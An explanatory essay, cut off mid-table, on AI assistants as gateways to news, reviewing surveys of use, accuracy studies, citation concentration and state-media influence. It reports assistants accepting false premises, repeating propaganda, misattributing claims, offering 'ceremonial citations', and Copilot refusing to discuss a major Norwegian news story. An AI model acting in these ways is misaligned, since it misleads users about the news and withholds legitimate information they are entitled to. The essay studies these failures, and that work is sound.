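# How an AI assistant should handle news when most people rely on it

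## What would it mean for an assistant to be the main gateway to news?

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions in its own words, often after searching the web. Many of the questions people ask it are about current events, such as what a new law does, who is standing in an election, or whether a ceasefire is holding. When it answers them, it is a gateway to news, a service through which people reach what others have reported. It has no reporters of its own, so almost everything it can tell a user about yesterday's events comes from something a journalist, official or witness published first. Search engines and social media feeds are older gateways of the same kind.

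Few people depend on assistants for news so far. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of an annual survey covering 48 markets, only 1% of respondents called AI their main source. How an assistant should behave if most people relied on it for news is therefore still a hypothetical question, but developers already answer parts of it when they decide how a model searches and writes about politics.

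### One question, step by step

Suppose a city capped rents a year ago, and a resident asks an assistant why the rent cap is failing.

The wording already contains a verdict. A neighbour who asks whether the cap is helping tenants wants the same news and may well get a different answer. The model's input also includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, in some products, notes saved from earlier chats, so a landlord and a tenant could type identical words and read different accounts. Aisvarya Chandrasekar warned in the Columbia Journalism Review in April 2026 that a chatbot's memory of a user can shape the information the user sees.

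The model then either searches or answers only from its training text, which stops at some date. Without a search, it can still write a fluent paragraph on rent control, but one that relies on older studies of other cities and leaves out this city's past year. Google handles part of this decision by rule. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results pages, for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a carousel of original reporting instead.

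If the model does search, it writes its own queries, which the user may never look at. A query about landlords selling up because of the cap returns different pages from a query about first-year data on rents and listings. Curation, meaning the choice of which events, facts and sources appear in an answer and in what order, therefore begins with the query, before the assistant has any pages to choose from.

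The search tool returns a list of candidates, and that list has gaps which have nothing to do with journalistic merit. The British think tank IPPR (2026) found that AI tools pay for and prioritise some outlets, use others' content for free, and leave out sources that block access. It also found that an assistant's sourcing can change overnight. From the candidates the model keeps a few. For the rent cap these might be a city report, a landlords' association statement and two local newspaper stories. If both newspapers rewrote the landlords' statement, the answer will look as though it rests on four sources when it rests on two. (Retrieval is the usual name for this whole stage, from the search to the choice of pages.)

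Balance is most visibly at issue when the model writes its answer. Suppose the pages show that rents rose more slowly than in the next city and that the number of flats on offer fell. The model can put either fact first, and either after a "but". It also has to handle the word "failing". If it simply explains the failure, it accepts the user's assumption, but if it opens by disputing the word, it can seem to side with the cap's defenders. Slant is a consistent lean towards one political side in selection, emphasis or wording, and an answer can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true. Different parts of the question also need different treatment. The number of flats on offer is a matter of record. Economists can study and disagree about whether the cap caused the fall. Whether slower rent rises are worth fewer flats depends on what a person values.

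An assistant's citations show which pages it used, but not normally which pages it passed over, what it searched for, or why it put one fact above another. Many readers will not open the links anyway. Lieb (2025) reported in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that Google users click on links less often when an AI summary appears.

The exchange often continues. The resident might ask whether the landlords' figures are reliable, or say that the answer sounds like city propaganda. The assistant repeats the steps for each follow-up with the earlier turns as added context, so an assumption from the first question can carry through the whole conversation. A follow-up is also the user's best chance to find out what the first answer left out, if the assistant can accurately explain how it chose its sources.

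### Compared with a broadcaster, a search page and a feed

| | Who selects | How many sources the user sees | Whether two users see the same thing | Whether an outsider can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | Editors | One outlet, with several voices on air | Yes, if they watch the same bulletin | Yes, from a recording |
| Search page | A ranking system, then the user, who picks a link | Many outlets side by side | Mostly, with differences by place and search history | Partly: anyone can repeat the query, but the ranking method is secret |
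| Social feed | A ranking system that draws on the user's contacts and past behaviour | Many accounts, one post after another | No | Barely, without the platform's data or volunteers' accounts |
| Assistant | The model and its search tool | One text with a handful of links | Not reliably: wording, memory and chance all change the answer | Partly: anyone can put test questions, but real conversations are private |

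Like a broadcaster, an assistant gives the user one finished account, but that account may be unique to the user, as a feed is. Few, if any, earlier mass gateways combined the two. A viewer who thinks a bulletin is unfair can point to a recording of something thousands of other people also saw, whereas a user who gets an unfair answer from an assistant may be the only person who ever reads it. However, a researcher can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times, changing one word each time, which would be impractical with an editor. Outsiders can therefore probably learn more about an assistant's general tendencies than about a newsroom's, but much less about what it told any particular person.

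Unlike an assistant, a search page also leaves the user to choose and read the articles. Ten headlines from ten outlets show that several accounts exist, even to someone who opens only one. When an assistant does the choosing and reading, the user has to infer from its text and links whether the outlets disagreed.

An assistant that serves as the main gateway to news could reduce or increase media pluralism, the public's access to many independent news sources and viewpoints. A country could keep all its newspapers and still lose much of its pluralism if one assistant drew on the same four for most answers. But an assistant can also bring together outlets and languages that few people would go through on their own. In the Reuters Institute survey, 35% of people who use chatbots for news said they do so to compile stories from different outlets, and 33% to translate. The Decoder's *More people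 get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* raises both possibilities, that personalized answers could fragment public discourse and that readers could meet a wider range of views. The outcome depends a good deal on how the assistant is designed.

Broadcasters write editorial guidelines for choices like these. The closest equivalent for an assistant is a behaviour specification, a document in which a developer publishes how its model should act. Editors at many organisations interpret their guidelines differently and make different mistakes, whereas a specification guides the training of a model that may answer millions of people. A slant in the document, or in the training meant to implement it, could therefore appear in every conversation on the subject.

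### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute found that 10% of people used AI chatbots for news each week in 2026, up from 7% in 2025. The share was 17% among those aged 18 to 24 and 5% in the oldest group. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) puts social media and video networks at 54%, television at 52% and news organisations' own sites and apps at 51%. Social media and video networks are also the main source of news for 30% of people, so AI assistants are still a very long way from being the main gateway.

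Growth has varied by country. Use doubled to 12% in Greece and to 14% in South Korea, where portals such as Naver had already combined search and news. It did not rise in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. Press Gazette puts use at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain.

Most people who use chatbots for news already follow it closely. Weekly use is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among those who look at the news once a day. It is also higher on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), which the Reuters Institute connects with those groups' greater interest in news. This limits what current evidence can show about a world where most people rely on an assistant for news, because they would have fewer ways of noticing a bad answer than someone who reads three newspapers and then asks a chatbot to explain a story.

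American polls give higher numbers, partly because they measure use "at least sometimes" instead of weekly use. According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of US adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes in 2025, and 75% never did. By 2026, 15% did and 65% never did, according to *Опрос* ("Poll"), a report on Pew's data by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026). These newer figures probably come from the late-August survey of 5,166 adults described in Pew's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (Atske, 2026). Only 3% used chatbots for news regularly, and 1% used them as their main source, compared with 21% for news sites and apps, 19% for social media and 12% for search engines. A separate July poll of 1,690 adults, Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), had similar results, with 4%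 using chatbots for news often, 15% sometimes and 61% never.

The increase Pew found and the flat American figure from the Reuters Institute don't necessarily conflict. Occasional use may have grown while weekly use stayed flat, and Pew asked its question later in the year.

The numbers are even lower for elections and breaking news. Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in mid-October, shortly before the midterm vote. Most of them wanted information about candidates or issues. In a Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, no more than 2% of any age group preferred chatbots for breaking news.

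All of these figures depend on what respondents count as news, and a broader question gives very different results. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 38% had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Only 9% said they used it for news (in the six countries with earlier data). Yet 24% had researched a topic with it and 18% had asked it factual questions, and some of those topics and questions must have concerned public affairs. The resident asking about the rent cap might well tick "answering factual questions" and leave "news" blank. So 9% probably underestimates how many people learn about current events from an assistant, though these data don't show by how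 much.

In the same survey, 57% of respondents saw or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in search results during the week. Most of them presumably used a search engine and got an AI answer without asking for one.

### Why people use assistants

Convenience is the most common reason people give for using AI. Simon reports that 64% chose a faster and easier answer as a main reason, and 56% chose the ability to ask in ordinary language and go back and forth. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources.

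The Reuters Institute asked specifically about news and got a similar result. The most common motive was wanting more depth or explanation (42%), ahead of speed (39%). The most common use was asking a follow-up question, also at 42%, which ranked first in 33 of 45 markets. About a third used chatbots to get the latest news (35%), to summarise it (34%) or to judge whether a news source was reliable (33%). Judging reliability ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. These users want an assistant to tell them which outlets to believe, so an error or slant in its judgement would affect how they read everything else.

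Few people name trust as their reason for using an assistant, but most of those who lack it may avoid using one. Across all respondents, 20% trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. Simon found that 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted the answers they got. Chatbot use is also higher in countries with more trust in chatbots, and the correlation is considerably stronger than for social media, where people come across news while doing something else. The surveys cannot rule out that people instead come to trust chatbots by using them.

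An assistant could become popular for news without being especially good at it. A developer with a poor record would lose users who chose mainly on reliability, but could keep those who chose for speed and ease. The Pew Research Center notes a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC that found significant problems in 45% of assistants' answers about news.

### Whether assistants will become the default

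Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, thinks chatbots could become a default place for factual answers within a decade. *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a ‘truth oracle’* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports his argument that errors will become rarer as companies connect language models to tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyse data. He compares this to the change in Wikipedia's reputation, which many people once distrusted and now treat as authoritative. But he also says this outcome is neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

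Narayanan expects "virtually all" straightforward factual questions, such as who is running for office, to move to chatbots, while journalists keep the contested questions and narrative reporting. This division of labour is plausible for newsrooms, but it is less clear that users will follow it. A resident who asks an assistant who is on the ballot can then ask which candidate is right about the rent cap, and the assistant has to respond in some way.

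Other observers expect a faster change. The Reuters Institute asked 17 experts for predictions for 2026, and one of the main themes was that AI systems are becoming a primary gateway to news, according to iMEdD Lab. If that means people deliberately turn to a chatbot for news, the year's survey figures fit it poorly, since 1% call AI their main source and there was no growth in four large Western countries.

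They fit better if the change comes through search. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they now use news sites and search engines less, with the bigger drop in search. Search engines are also adding their own AI answers. Google still keeps most hard news out of AI Overviews, but it can reverse that decision. If it did, a large number of people would start getting news from an assistant without choosing to, including many who say they don't trust one.

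## How accurately do assistants report the news today?

Whether people are right to distrust assistants depends a lot on what they ask. In tests during 2026, the better assistants usually answered plain questions about well-covered events correctly. They did much worse when the question contained a mistake, when few outlets had covered the event, or when the best coverage was in Hindi. Most of the evidence comes from three large studies whose headline figures seem to conflict. One found significant problems in 45% of answers, another found that the best chatbots were over 90% accurate, and a third found that only 2.5% of sentences in news summaries contradicted the original article.

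### Three studies and their headline figures

The 45% figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a judgement that the cited source did not make). Significant problems were most common in sourcing, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

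In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how well six chatbots with web search answered questions about recent news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they generated questions from that day's BBC articles in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each of the 2,100 questions was about one specific detail, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks, and had five possible answers. Four chatbots got more than 90% right, from 90.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 got 85.0%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%.

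Summarising is a different task because the assistant already has the article. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American outlets, produced by the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. In an average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. In 90 summaries that the researchers read closely, most faults were loose wording or added background, and outright invention was rare.

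| | EBU and BBC | Suzgun and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | May 2026 | July 2026 |
| Task | Answer an open question | Pick one of five answers about a detail | Summarise a given article |
| Judge | Journalists at the broadcasters | An answer key drawn from the BBC article | A language model, validated against human ratings |
| What counts as a fault | A significant problem on any of five criteria | The wrong option | A sentence the article doesn't support |
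| Headline figure | 45% of answers had a significant problem | The best four chatbots were over 90% accurate | 82.8% of sentences had support |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the difference is that the models changed. The BBC ran an earlier version of its test in December 2024 and found significant problems in 51% of answers. About six months later, the figure was 37% in the BBC's part of the EBU study. ChatGPT and Gemini then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old models. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study in 2026. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

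Gemini also accounts for a good deal of the 45%. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%. The four had similar rates of accuracy problems (18% to 22%). Gemini's trouble was with sourcing. It often wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published. The EBU thinks its own request to use the broadcaster's reporting may have caused this. If so, ordinary users would see it less often.

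The multiple-choice format makes the chatbots look more accurate than they are. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on a single day with and without the five options, and accuracy fell from about 87% to about 71% without them. The options help even a chatbot that hasn't found the answer. On the American and Canadian questions, chatbots without web search still picked the right option 51% to 61% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

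The closest comparable figures from the two studies are about 29% of answers wrong in 2026 and 20% with a significant accuracy problem in 2025. The 2026 questions were much harder, so the difference doesn't mean that assistants got worse. They asked for an exact detail from an article a few hours old, whereas the broadcasters' 2025 questions included how many countries would host the World Cup.

The browser study measures errors by sentence instead of by whole answer. The 90 summaries that the researchers read closely had about ten sentences each. If 2.5% of sentences contradict the article and these errors fall at random, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad summaries. Many of the contradictions are also presumably small. Even so, a system whose summaries are described as "broadly accurate" could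 be fairly similar in quality to one with a 20% rate of accuracy problems.

Individual broadcasters found significant problems in 26% to 67% of answers to the same core questions. Language and local coverage may explain some of this range, but some probably comes from how strict the journalists were. Spain's RTVE, for example, objected when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", because the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". A language model checking sentences against an article might well accept that wording.

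Broadcasters also have a stake in the result. Assistants use their reporting and may take their audience, and in its report the EBU asks for more control over how assistants use news content and more prominence for public broadcasters. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. These interests are a reason for caution about the 45%, which depends on what a journalist considers significant and includes harm to the broadcasters themselves, such as opinions wrongly attributed to them. They are a weaker reason to doubt the individual errors, many of which anyone can check. The broadcasters also reported that assistants had improved, although that finding does little to support their requests.

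### Most errors start with the search

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot had found nothing adequate, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right topic with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the right page. All three models agreed on just over half of the cases, so the exact shares are uncertain, but it would take a lot of mislabelling to change the overall pattern.

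Pages whose details differ from the original article's are a particular problem because they produce convincing mistakes. A BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The chatbots answered from English-language maritime pages that put the figure at 10–12%, so a user who clicked the link would find a real page that agreed with the answer.

How often an assistant cites pages is also a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and came third. In the EBU study, the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims.

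If the search finds little coverage, the assistant should say so. Developers seem to have moved their products in the opposite direction. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims and rates news sites, tested ten leading AI tools in August 2024 and again a year later (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). The tools declined to answer 31% of its questions about the news in the first test and none in the second, while the rate at which they repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard links both changes to the arrival of live web search, which gave chatbots material on almost any story, including pages full of falsehoods.

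Going back to frequent refusals would be a poor fix. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of Norway's biggest recent stories, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits. It would be more useful to summarize the few available reports, name the outlets, and say that no other coverage turned up. The assistant also has to avoid treating a lack of coverage as evidence that something didn't happen. When Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on a Georgian broadcaster's site, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one.

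### Old facts in new answers

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the pope. He had died in April, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Relying on a 2006 article, Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

Fast-moving stories are even harder, because pages that were accurate when published may now be out of date. The EBU found that 47% of answers about the death toll of that year's earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, not counting problems with sourcing. Some of these answers repeated an American estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths without explaining that it was a forecast made just after the earthquake.

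The obvious remedy is to put a date on anything that could have changed. A death toll "as of Tuesday" is still true on Friday, even if rescuers have found more victims by then. In the rent-cap example, the assistant should say which month its figures for flats on offer come from, because a count from the cap's first few weeks would be a poor guide to its first year. This only works if the assistant checks when each page was published and, where two pages disagree, considers whether one is out of date.

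Even when each fact is dated, though, an assistant can get the order of events wrong. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during the appeal, and the BBC's reviewer called the error unfair to the police. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for developers and newsrooms, lists outdated facts, muddled chronology and unsupported claims about causes as separate kinds of error.

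### Questions that contain a mistake

People misremember the news, so some of their questions will be based on things that never happened. To test how chatbots handle such questions, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in real stories, for instance by crediting a statistic to the Heritage Foundation when it came from another group. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

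These scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. To be marked right, a chatbot had to choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", even if another option contained the real statistic. In an ordinary conversation, it could give the statistic and correct the attribution. In its reasoning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 78% of the false premises, but it scored only 46%, and at least some of that gap may come from the format. The test was also small, with 100 English questions per chatbot over four days.

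NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later experiment with more encouraging results. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

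Newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the material was also easier. Widespread propaganda stories tend to attract fact-checks, which a chatbot can find, but nobody had published corrections of details that researchers had just made up. Most users' ordinary mistakes are probably more like the made-up details, so NPR's result doesn't settle how well assistants handle them.

NPR also found that the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but that the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the false stories they addressed, while Google's usually succeeded. This is a problem because many people see such summaries without asking for them. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context.

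An assistant should check what a question assumes before it answers, and put any correction first. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph.

The check has to rely on a fresh search, because a model working from memory can mistake a true claim for a false one. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called this a misconception and suggested that it might have come from science fiction films. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

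### The gap between languages

Every chatbot in the BBC-based test did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%. Accuracy in the other five languages was between 89% and 91%, so chatbots don't do worse in every language other than English. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots wrote and reasoned well in Hindi but often missed the relevant Hindi articles and used English pages instead. English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions.

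The test may account for some of the gap. All the queries came from servers in the United States, which could have favoured English pages. BBC Hindi also publishes more of the local stories that chatbots handle less well in any language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topic, the chatbots still did worse in Hindi.

An assistant should therefore search in the language of the place where something happened, whatever language the user writes in. Local reporters usually have the details first, and sometimes they are the only ones who have them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a chatbot that found the only source debunking certain conspiracy theories, a Turkish one, and explained it in English.

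A chatbot's accuracy can depend on the language of the question. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China's government. In response to ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

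Ten claims is a small sample, and the chatbots included old models such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0. Three of the 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. But Lin and Blachez's explanation is plausible. State media dominate the Mandarin web, and foreign outlets report little of Taiwan's local news, so a search finds few independent accounts. Where a government controls much of the press in a language, an assistant should look for independent outlets in that language, compare them with coverage from elsewhere, and tell the user if only state media have reported something.

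### Opinion and partisan tone

The EBU found significant problems with separating opinion from fact in only 6% of answers, but those problems can change who seems to be right. When Radio-Canada asked Copilot how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot said they matched the tariffs of America's trading partners, which was the White House's explanation and one that several economists had disputed. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported what critics said. Attributing each claim to the person or body that made it would have fixed both answers.

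An assistant can also distort opinion by removing it. Xia and colleagues found that summaries toned down the anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it, and introduced anger into only 2% of those that did not. About three in ten articles with a left or right slant got a less slanted summary, and neutral articles almost always got a neutral one. This is mostly an improvement for readers who want the facts without the anger or slant.

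However, the effect differed by party. Summaries neutralised 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 23% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Edge had the widest gap, neutralising 53% of pro-Republican articles and 24% of anti-Republican ones.

The sample had about five anti-Republican articles for every pro-Republican one. If summaries neutralise the two groups at those average rates, the ratio rises to between six and seven to one, ignoring any stance that summaries add to neutral articles. The ratio for Democrats barely changes from just under three to one. Summaries can therefore make the coverage as a whole more lopsided even if they are individually more neutral than the articles.

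Xia and colleagues suggest that this may be because the articles' writers express favourable and hostile stances differently. Criticism might rest more often on reported events, such as a court ruling, and praise on adjectives that any summary would drop. If so, a developer couldn't equalise the rates without making some summaries less faithful to their articles. A better rule would be that a summary of a news report can leave out the reporter's loaded wording, but a summary of an opinion column must keep the opinion, including any anger, and make clear whose it is.

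## Which news sources do assistants choose, and how should they choose?

Researchers who count the links in AI answers have found that each product links most often to a small group of news outlets. Assistants also link to thousands of little-known sites.

AI assistants differ widely in which news sources they use. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) tested four AI tools on 100 British news queries. ChatGPT used the Guardian as a source in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4% and the BBC in none, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in about half of theirs. Licensing deals and publishers' blocks on AI companies explain part of the difference. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports that, on average, 34% of a tool's links to journalism went to a single news brand. Even on Suzgun and colleagues' BBC-based questions,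 Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined 366,000 links in answers that 12 models gave to real users in spring 2025. Only 9% of the links went to news outlets, and few of those outlets had low credibility ratings. The outlets leaned left, judging by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. When users compared two answers that both cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets predicted which answer they preferred. A developer might therefore gain few users by choosing better outlets.

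### Measuring concentration

Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If three outlets receive 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's news traffic, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. If an assistant gives the same outlets 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the index for citations is 70² + 20² + 10² = 5,400, about 1.4 times as high.

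Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized outlets that would produce the same index. That number is 2.6 for the traffic and 1.9 for the citations. Counting outlets with the same owner together raises the index further. If one company owns the two smaller outlets, it has half the traffic, and the index by owner is 50² + 50² = 5,000.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) uses Wikipedia and Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news sites, and estimates how concentrated news traffic is in 77 countries. It then compares traffic with citations from seven AI systems. For the five systems with the best data, citations were between 1.23 times (Grok) and 2.08 times (Gemini) as concentrated as traffic in the median country. When outlets were grouped by owner, the range was 1.11 to 1.79 times.

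The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries, so the assistants weren't simply exaggerating the lead of each country's most popular outlet. Although they have different favourites, their rankings of outlets were closer to one another than to the traffic rankings.

Carragher and Carley also estimated that concentration in the United States would rise by 33.3% if all search traffic passed through Google's AI Overviews and readers went to outlets in proportion to the citations. By the same measure, the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026, raises concentration by 9.9%.

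The scenario assumes that readers follow citations, but by one estimate they open only about one AI link in twenty. It is therefore better evidence of whose reporting the answers would draw on than of where readers would go. When people mostly read the answers, though, the sources behind those answers may matter more.

The data have other weaknesses. The main citation counts are a snapshot from a commercial panel with undisclosed prompts, weighted towards English and the United States. Only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites have a known owner. The counts also omit pages that an assistant read but did not cite. *Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) found that one agent rejected 71.7% of the sources it considered in a small experiment with an older Claude model.

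AI answers also cite few sources, which could account for some of the extra concentration. If an assistant always takes the top few search results, a shorter list leaves out more of the smaller outlets. A short list wouldn't have this effect if the assistant chose outlets at random in proportion to traffic, because even with one citation per answer, it would match the traffic shares over thousands of answers. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, counted an average of 14.7 links per answer for ChatGPT, 8.4 for Copilot and 7.3 for Gemini. In Carragher and Carley's data, ChatGPT's citations are the least concentrated of the three and Gemini's the most. Three products are too few to show that list length affects concentration, but longer source lists may be an easy partial remedy.

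### AI-generated pages

Many of the extra links in longer lists lead to sites that nobody has vetted. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most-cited sites, few of them news outlets, received 24% of the citations, and 59% of all cited sites appeared only once.

A detection tool classified about 16% of the cited pages it could check as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. About 97% of the flagged pages were outside the top 25 sites. The true share may be higher, since the tool missed roughly three in ten articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text.

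An AI-generated page about the news usually contains no first-hand reporting, so citing it adds no evidence, even if the page is accurate. If the page repeats a newspaper's mistake, the assistant may treat the repetition as confirmation.

### State media

Carragher and Carley found that when people asked questions in their country's own language, assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with similar traffic. Russia and China account for most of this result, and it does not appear with English prompts. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 61% as many as predicted. The gap therefore seems to come more from assistants citing commercial outlets too little than from citing state outlets too much. One likely reason is that state media are often free to read, while many commercial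 publishers charge readers or block AI companies.

State media also shape the model itself through its training data, so better retrieval would not entirely remove their influence. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 million Chinese-language documents from an open training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found substantial overlap in wording in 1.64% of the documents, and in up to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer that excluded those sites from training would still keep most of the copied text.

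The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters saw both answers in one language, without labels, and judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%.

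The researchers also tested 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' answers in its language favored the government, compared with their answers in English. That result is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models train on. The main tests also used old models, but Waight and colleagues replicated three of their six studies with the newest models at the time of publication. An assistant could therefore retrieve good independent reports and still describe them in phrases it learned from state media.

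### A curated collection against the open web

If the open web is this uneven, a developer might prefer to limit the assistant to vetted sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches before Iceland's referendum on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 expert-written articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

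The web answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time, against 48.5% for the curated collection, whose articles dated from 2011 to 2013. When the collection lacked the necessary material, the model usually said so. But the students flagged at least one source, usually as untrustworthy, in 35% of the web answers they reviewed. Answers with flagged sources read about as well as the others, so an ordinary reader would have had little warning. Most flags were one reviewer's opinion, and the reviewers could see which answers came from the web.

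The web answers never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. But when the researchers ran the same questions through the same model and search tool a few days apart, with a nearly identical prompt and a fixed format for listing citations, RÚV received 50 citations, about 4% of the total. A developer could evidently drop or restore a country's main broadcaster through a technical change unrelated to journalism.

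In the rerun, listing trusted sites in the prompt only raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. A rule for choosing sources would probably have to be part of the search tool or the model's training to have much effect.

### Four rules for choosing sources

Suppose an assistant looks for news about the rent cap, finds these six pages, and has room to cite three.

| Outlet | Audience | Reliability rating | Owner | What the page contains |
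|---|---|---|---|---|
| National broadcaster | Largest | High | Public body | A summary of the city daily's story |
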